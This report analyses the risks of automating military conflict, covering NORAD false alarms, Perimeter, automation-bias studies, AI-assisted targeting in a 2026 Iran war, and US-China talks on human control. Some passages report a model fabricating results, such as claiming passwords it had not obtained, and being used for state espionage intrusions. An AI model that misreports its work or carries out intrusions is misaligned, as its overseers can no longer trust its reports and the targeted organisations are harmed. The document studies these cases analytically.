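The fall ended soon after an automatic stop. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago exchange's computers detected that the next trade would move the price too far, and they paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to climb rapidly five seconds after trading resumed, and by 3.06 they had recovered nearly all their losses. The regulators' staff concluded that a pause gives traders time to reassess and programs time to reset, according to the extract in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). That is plausible, but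 low prices were also attracting buyers by then, so we cannot tell from one episode how much the pause contributed. Regulators nonetheless added more of these "circuit breakers". The new rules required exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports.

### Why nobody could halt a flash war

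Paul Scharre, who doubts that military AI amounts to a true arms race, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that spirals out of control as quickly as prices did that afternoon. In an article excerpted by CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where he works, he points out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have.

An exchange can pause all trading at once because every trade passes through its computers. It can also undo some of the damage, as exchanges did after the flash crash when they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No institution has that kind of control over two navies, and none could reverse the sinking of a frigate. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot switch off anyone's software, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

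The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces build automatic safeguards modelled on circuit breakers. Each navy could do this alone. Its defence might stop after ten replies and wait for an officer, which would end the exchange in the earlier example at about six times the strength of the original signal. But the pause would bind only one side, so an enemy that knew the rule could provoke ten replies and then attack while the defence was waiting. A navy could reduce this risk by pausing only the part of the system that hits back and keeping the part that blocks intruders running.

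Competition makes such limits harder to keep. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, had asked how America would respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions.

The comparison with markets has limits. The trading programs already had direct control of the money, whereas a flash war requires governments to have given machines similar control over weapons. Trading programs also interact millions of times a day, so firms have many chances to learn how they affect each other. Rival military systems interact much less often, so a loop has fewer chances to start, but engineers will also have less experience to draw on when one does.

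### The timetables of 1914

The fear that a mechanism could take the decision to go to war away from leaders is older than computers. In 1914 the European armies depended on railways, and their staffs had spent years working out which train would carry which regiment. Germany's plan was the most rigid. It sent most of the army west against France and required troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days, so for Germany mobilising meant invading Belgium.

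On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II received a message suggesting that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The historian A. J. P. Taylor later argued from such episodes that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen.

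Other evidence suggests that the leaders had more freedom to change course than this. The head of the German army's railway section was so offended by Moltke's answer that he later published a book to show that he could have turned much of the army round. Wilhelm did halt the advance into Luxembourg that evening, and let it resume only when the message from London turned out to be a misunderstanding. In Russia, Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it the same night after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered it again the next day under pressure from his ministers and generals. The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg argues that the leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to and chose to risk it.

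Taylor's critics have the stronger case, since two monarchs did halt their military plans, if only for hours. But the plans still mattered because they made delay look dangerous and left no prepared alternative to a war on two fronts. AI that drafts a commander's options could have a similar effect, even without control over weapons, if it offered only the options its designers had prepared.

### False alarms at NORAD

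On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. After six minutes satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and the officers in charge decided against retaliation.

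The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack for a test had somehow transferred its data to the live display. It calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

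In one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The president would have had three to seven minutes to decide. The Archive dates this alarm to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

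The cause of the June alarm is clearer. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced it to a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. The messages normally showed zero incoming missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack, so the crews ran to their planes and started the engines.

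Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between posts. People also acted rather mechanically that night. A Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference, partly to end the incident. This set off another alert procedure, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

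Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly assessed the machines' errors. Their figures partly support this. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have been a threat to North America, and four of the more serious threat assessment conferences. They have no record of ever calling the final kind, which would have included the president.

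The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. According to the Archive's summary, he argues that the same errors could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and set off a "chain reaction", and an official would not rule it out. As far as the record shows, the Soviets did not respond to the alerts with alerts of their own. Leonid Brezhnev sent a letter of complaint five days after the 1979 alarm.

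### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who had to judge whether it was real, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only the five missiles on his screen, and he treated the warning as a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that if he had reported it as genuine, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. But those leaders could also have doubted the warning. Defense One (2015) contrasts Petrov with the trading programs of 2010, which acted too quickly for anyone to use common sense and intervene.

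People can also bias a machine with their own fears. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

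In the 1980s the Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

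By these accounts, the machine determined who held authority, but people still decided whether to launch. It is less clear how freely the officers could have decided, since they would have had a machine's report that nuclear weapons had exploded, silence from Moscow, and orders written for exactly that situation. The Archive notes that only the Russian authorities could settle how the system later developed, by releasing their records.

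### When people defer to the machine

A person in Petrov's position is a safeguard only if they are willing to disbelieve what the screen shows. Automation bias can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for errors of commission among 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

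The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer 18 per cent of the time and cadets 8 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Participants far more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. This happened in 45 per cent of all cases in which the AI contradicted a member of the public and 44 per cent of those in which it contradicted a cadet. Since these cases include ones in which the AI was wrong, participants must have rejected an even larger share of the correct advice that contradicted them.

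Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description hardly affected the public. That fits the idea that military training teaches people when to trust a machine. But the experiment did not vary the training, and a classroom exercise is very different from a night on duty at NORAD. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

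In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the original version of the task with 9,000 adults and found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. An officer who has taken a short training course could therefore be more likely to trust AI too much than one with no training.

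Overriding a machine can be just as deadly as trusting it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. An organisation's training, doctrine and procedures can also bias operators towards trusting the machine, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS, the system on the *Vincennes*. The paper adds that efforts to reduce this bias can work but do not prevent every accident.

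### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might remove people from a nuclear decision to make its threats more believable. Threatening a nuclear power with nuclear weapons is like a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system could similarly convince a rival that the government can't back down.

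Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 800 members of the British public read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a second version with an explicit nuclear threat. About half were told that Putin would decide whether to launch, and the rest that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

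Automation raised people's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

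The third experiment involved 117 members of the British parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the system was automatic, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when the system was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with one, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

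This is modest evidence that automated threats work. The sample of politicians was small, and on the original seven-point scale their answers moved by only 0.18 of a point. The researchers also told every participant that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this, or to prove that it had not kept a secret way to switch the system off. The Soviet Union never used Perimeter to make such a threat, since it kept the system secret.

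But a government may be tempted to adopt such a system even without good evidence for it. The threat in these experiments depends on early-warning sensors, the kind of equipment that failed in 1983. If nobody can stop a system from carrying out its threat in a real crisis, nobody can stop it after a false alarm either. If both sides adopted such systems, neither could back down.

### How AI could make a crisis safer

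AI could also make accidental war less likely by making warning systems more accurate. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about one in a thousand. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about one in a hundred. A government could then take each alarm more seriously, and it would face far fewer of them.

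The same calculation helps explain why people stayed calm in 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations with Moscow were fairly relaxed, so officers were sceptical from the start. If the chance of an attack that day had been one in a thousand, as it might be in a severe crisis, the same alarm from the original system would have had about an even chance of being real.

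Adding a second, independent sensor helps even more than improving the first. If radars and satellites each gave a false alarm one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. American officers relied on this kind of check in 1980. AI that combined all the sensors into a single assessment could remove the check, because one fault could then corrupt everything the officers saw. The faulty chip nearly had this effect, since it was in the equipment that passed on NORAD's conclusions, but some of the sensors also reported directly to the other command posts, so officers there could still check the warning.

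More reliable machines also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments, which found that participants made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has not seen a false alarm in twenty years may be less ready than Petrov to recognise one.

Another argument is that AI gives leaders more time to think, because it can sort through satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages far faster than analysts can. Even an automatic retaliation system could help, because a leader who is certain that an attack would be answered has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Some people who worked on Perimeter later defended it this way. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have proposed that the United States develop its own automated response system, mainly because new weapons leave so little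 time to react. Almost all the other scholars Schwartz and Horowitz review, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in taking people out of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some reason to trust people with that decision. President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the air force would attack the site that fired it. On 27 October a missile shot one down and killed the pilot. A system programmed with the agreed rule would have bombed the site, but Kennedy held back the attack, and the two sides reached a settlement the next day.

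Cases like this probably make human leaders look safer than they are, because a crisis that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics from around the world played out a nuclear crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Language models have not shown much more restraint than people when they play the leaders of rival states, so replacing people with machines would not obviously be an improvement.

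The benefits of AI therefore depend on how a government uses it. A navy could use AI to look for reasons why a warning might be false, and leave the response to officers under a different command. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar separation between the people who judge whether an attack is under way and those who respond to it. The time that AI saves could also easily be lost, because if both navies use faster analysis to shoot sooner, their commanders will have no more time to think than before.

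## How much of war is being handed to machines now?

Machines now do a large share of the work that leads up to an attack, and some of the work after a person orders one. Public evidence suggests that people still make most decisions to use force. The clearest exceptions are missile-defense weapons, which can fire without an order for each shot.

This evidence concerns the second of the four claims, that states delegate real decisions to AI systems. There is much better evidence about the United States than about China, partly because American officials have had to explain themselves to judges and reporters.

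### Choosing targets in Iran

The best-documented large-scale use of AI in war is giving advice. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of a program called the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month the total had reached 13,000.

Maven, which Palantir runs for the Pentagon, combines satellite images and many other kinds of intelligence on one screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that officers can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the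 weapons. Officers then reviewed the proposals.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have had more than 86 seconds of attention, because many officers worked at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small". There is no public figure for how long a typical review lasted or how often officers rejected what Maven proposed. Those two figures would do much to show whether officers were making the decisions or, because of automation bias and haste, were in effect just approving Maven's proposals.

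It is also unclear how much of this work language models did. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a court in June that Maven contained a version of xAI's Grok, which supported missions "including targeting".

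Some headlines went further than the court papers. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* refers to Stanley's statement that American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but he credited Maven, not Grok in particular. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that he said in mid-March that forces in Iran were still using Anthropic's products and that it would take more than a month to start replacing them. If the 96 hours were the first of the war, Claude was probably the main language model involved. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's value, because it was asking the judge to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI's data centre. The filing did not describe Grok making battlefield decisions on its own.

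Maven's older record suggests why a person should check its work. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, it correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then.

The faster strikes that Maven made possible did not decide the war either. By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory.

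### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor puts the toll at 156, including 120 children.

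KEYT reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ.

In the earliest accounts, officials told The New York Times in March that the error was probably a common human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Analysts had believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that it had since gained walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

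Later reports put more of the blame on how the military handled its information. According to The Decoder, the military missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that alerts in the targeting platform had warned officials to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency".

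Two reports from the autumn give AI a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) reported that the unreleased review listed reliance on Maven among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not describing evidence from the inquiry.

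All of these accounts could be true at once. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, Maven can pass the error to an officer within minutes, and the officer may approve the strike because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

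It is not publicly known whether Maven ranked the school as a target or only displayed an entry from an older list, whether a language model processed the file, who saw the alerts, or how long anyone looked. It is hardest to establish whether planners working more slowly would have noticed the mistake. Minab is therefore little help in judging the quality of the AI, but it is strong evidence that a person can approve a strike without anyone having properly checked the target.

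### Weapons that finish an attack

In Ukraine, some drones carry out the last part of an attack by themselves. A pilot normally steers a small drone by video, but jamming or a low hill often cuts the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. On newer drones, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then finds the same vehicle in each new image and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. No controlled test supports those figures, but the advantage is large enough to explain why both armies want the technology.

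The pilot still decides what to attack and delegates only the execution to the drone. However, once the link is lost, nobody can call off the drone if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. Both sides sometimes avoid this risk by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact.

Software that finds its own targets is less useful so far. A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets without a pilot, using a processor from the American company Nvidia. That report comes from Russia's enemy and does not cover how often Russia uses the drone that way. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that armed drones in Libya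 had been capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had chosen a victim by itself.

The evidence for automatic fire is much firmer in defence. American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. People decide when to switch on its automatic mode and what kinds of object it may shoot at. It then detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without further orders, because a missile flying just above the sea may leave only seconds to respond. Most of this is conventional programming, decades older than language models.

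Even a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq detected what seemed to be an enemy missile in April 2003. The commander had the launchers readied but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired anyway and killed the pilot of an American navy jet.

American policy permits all of this. A Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the Pentagon could delegate much more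 to machines without breaking its own rule.

### Where machines are likeliest to meet

Language models have acted most independently in computer espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

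That share measures only the work done, so it leaves out the decisions people made. They chose the organisations to attack and approved the most important steps. The model also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public, so people had to check its results.

Some security researchers doubted the report, mainly because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces others would need to verify it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in presenting its models as both powerful and closely watched. But admitting that foreign spies had used its product was embarrassing, and only Anthropic could see what the model had been asked to do. The episode is fairly good evidence that a model can do most of the work in an espionage campaign, though weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

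If Anthropic identified the group correctly, hackers working for China used an American model against targets that probably included American ones. The antagonism came from the users' instructions, and the model's country of origin did not prevent it. In a similar case in July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that relied on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, and linked it with moderate confidence to hackers working for Russian military intelligence.

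Such operations no longer seem to need a state. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. If criminals can do this, a navy that finds an intruder in its network will have more trouble telling whether a government sent it.

Cyber conflict is where two states' machines are most likely to engage each other without human involvement. A drone has to travel to its target, which gives people some time to notice it. An intruding program can act many times a second, so a defence that waits for an officer's decision may respond too late. Blocking an intruder is also easier to hand over to machines than firing a missile, because it is usually reversible and kills nobody. Many organisations already let software disconnect a suspicious computer without human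 approval.

Machines have fought each other this way, but only in a contest. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had seven computers in Las Vegas search each other's software for weaknesses and repair their own for hours without human help. The network was closed, so mistakes could not affect anyone else.

Letting a defence strike back outside its own network is more dangerous. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told *Wired* about a National Security Agency program called MonsterMind, which he said could do this automatically. He warned that attackers could route an attack through another country, making the program hit back at the wrong one. The agency has not confirmed his account, and there is no public proof that any government has authorised such a system to retaliate without approval.

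Valeriano, Jensen and Maness found in *Cyber Strategy* (2018) that rival states rarely answered cyber operations with something more severe. But people decided on most of those responses, often over weeks or months. Two automatic defences would respond to each other without that delay, so this record is a poor guide to how they would behave.

### What China has written and bought

Chinese leaders have said they want AI in their armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligent warfare", and Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese military writers, who often call this "intelligentised" warfare, expect AI to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that one side can understand a battle and act before the other does. American officials describe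 Maven in similar terms.

Procurement records show the army is spending money on these ideas. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, found 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, many of them private companies or universities. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same work would have taken a team of human planners 48 hours.

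Such records show what the army wants and whom it pays, but rarely whether the product worked, whether soldiers use it, or what it may do without permission. The army does not publish its most sensitive contracts. A claim about 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds is not evidence that a commander would have been wise to follow the results.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no equivalent of the Iran campaign to examine. Not all Chinese officers share the enthusiasm for military AI found in official documents. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many worried about poor data, unreliable systems and losing control of escalation.

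The Chinese Communist Party's insistence on control over the army could make it more or less willing to hand military decisions to machines. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer machines, which do not form factions or refuse orders. But they might also be reluctant to let a system take any action that Beijing had not approved. The public record does not show which concern is prevailing, so an American planner who assumes that China has already handed over its decisions is going well beyond the evidence.

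### When a developer refuses

AI companies could slow delegation by refusing to support it, and Anthropic has tried. Its dispute with the Pentagon escalated after American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a Pentagon official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the operation.

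Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a warning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, feared that the model might refuse to work during the next raid. He said he realised the Pentagon was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

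Courts have since ruled both ways. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". But the Pentagon had also blacklisted the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

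Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

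So far the refusal has changed who supplies the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon does. Anthropic's two limits allowed targeting advice that officers review, so Claude was still used in the Iran war. When the company would not permit more uses, the Pentagon turned to others, including xAI. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage other developers from setting their own limits. Delegation would slow more if every leading developer refused, but the Pentagon could still use open models or build its own.

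The dispute also showed how hard it is to stop using a model during a war. The government began to cut ties with Anthropic the day before the attack on Iran, but its forces there still depended on the company's products more than two weeks later. If officers had found a dangerous flaw in the model, they would have faced the same choice between continuing to use it and losing part of their planning system.

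### What people still decide

People still decide whether to go to war. President Trump gave the order to attack Iran, and there is no public evidence that a machine has ever made such a choice for a government. It is harder to know how much AI shapes what leaders read before they decide. By every public account, people also decide whether to use nuclear weapons, though outsiders know little about the current state of Russia's Perimeter system.

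Below that level, people set the aims of a campaign, choose which kinds of target are allowed, and approve most attacks on people. For Maven, the evidence of that approval comes largely from officials with an interest in saying that humans were in charge. It is enough to reject the idea that AI ran the war by itself, but it does not show how carefully anyone considered each strike.

With today's technology, a commander would still choose whether to send the frigate to the reef. But if a missile approached, the ship's guns could fire without human approval, and the navy's network defences could cut off an intruder before anyone ashore had read the alert.

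## What restrains rival powers from automating conflict?

Rival powers' own caution is the main restraint on automating conflict. The United States and China have agreed in general terms that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they are setting up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government has published any limit it has accepted for the other's sake, and neither can check what the other's military software does. The claim that human and diplomatic restraints would fail in a crisis is hard to test because the two governments have built so few diplomatic ones.

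### Three steps in two years

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took the first step toward limiting the automation of conflict in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, which by every public account both governments already left to people. Their officials held only one meeting on AI before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024.

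In September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents.

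The United States and China described their agreement on AI in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. Beijing's text, however, does not use it.

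Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the program that mislabels a cutter at the reef is not one. The choice of term may be only a matter of taste, but an officer deciding whether to report the mistake would need to know that both governments counted the program as superintelligence.

The third step is the most relevant to automated conflict and the least documented. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

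Beijing's published account of the meeting does not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report whether Trump accepted the proposal, and the proposal does not mention military operations. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

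Bessent may be right despite the omission, since governments leave a lot out of these summaries and Xi's general phrase is compatible with the narrower rule. But Bessent presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm.

Little has happened since. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The governments had also promised an exchange under the new dialogue by the end of November. Xinhua did not name the dialogue or the incident channel in its account of the Shenzhen summit, so it is unclear whether the summit was that exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

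### What the rule would allow

Bessent's phrases describe different rules. If humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, the Phalanx guns on American warships break the rule whenever they fire at a missile in automatic mode. A rule that only requires humans to launch major operations would allow this and almost everything else. Trump ordered the attack on Iran, so the whole campaign would have complied with the looser rule, however quickly officers approved the targets that Maven proposed.

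At the reef, the narrower rule would not apply until very late, because cutting a data link, probing a network and sending one frigate are not major military operations. Every automatic response in a feedback loop could fall below the threshold. A human would certainly be involved by the time someone proposed a major operation, but that person might have to choose between bad options using evidence from a damaged radar network.

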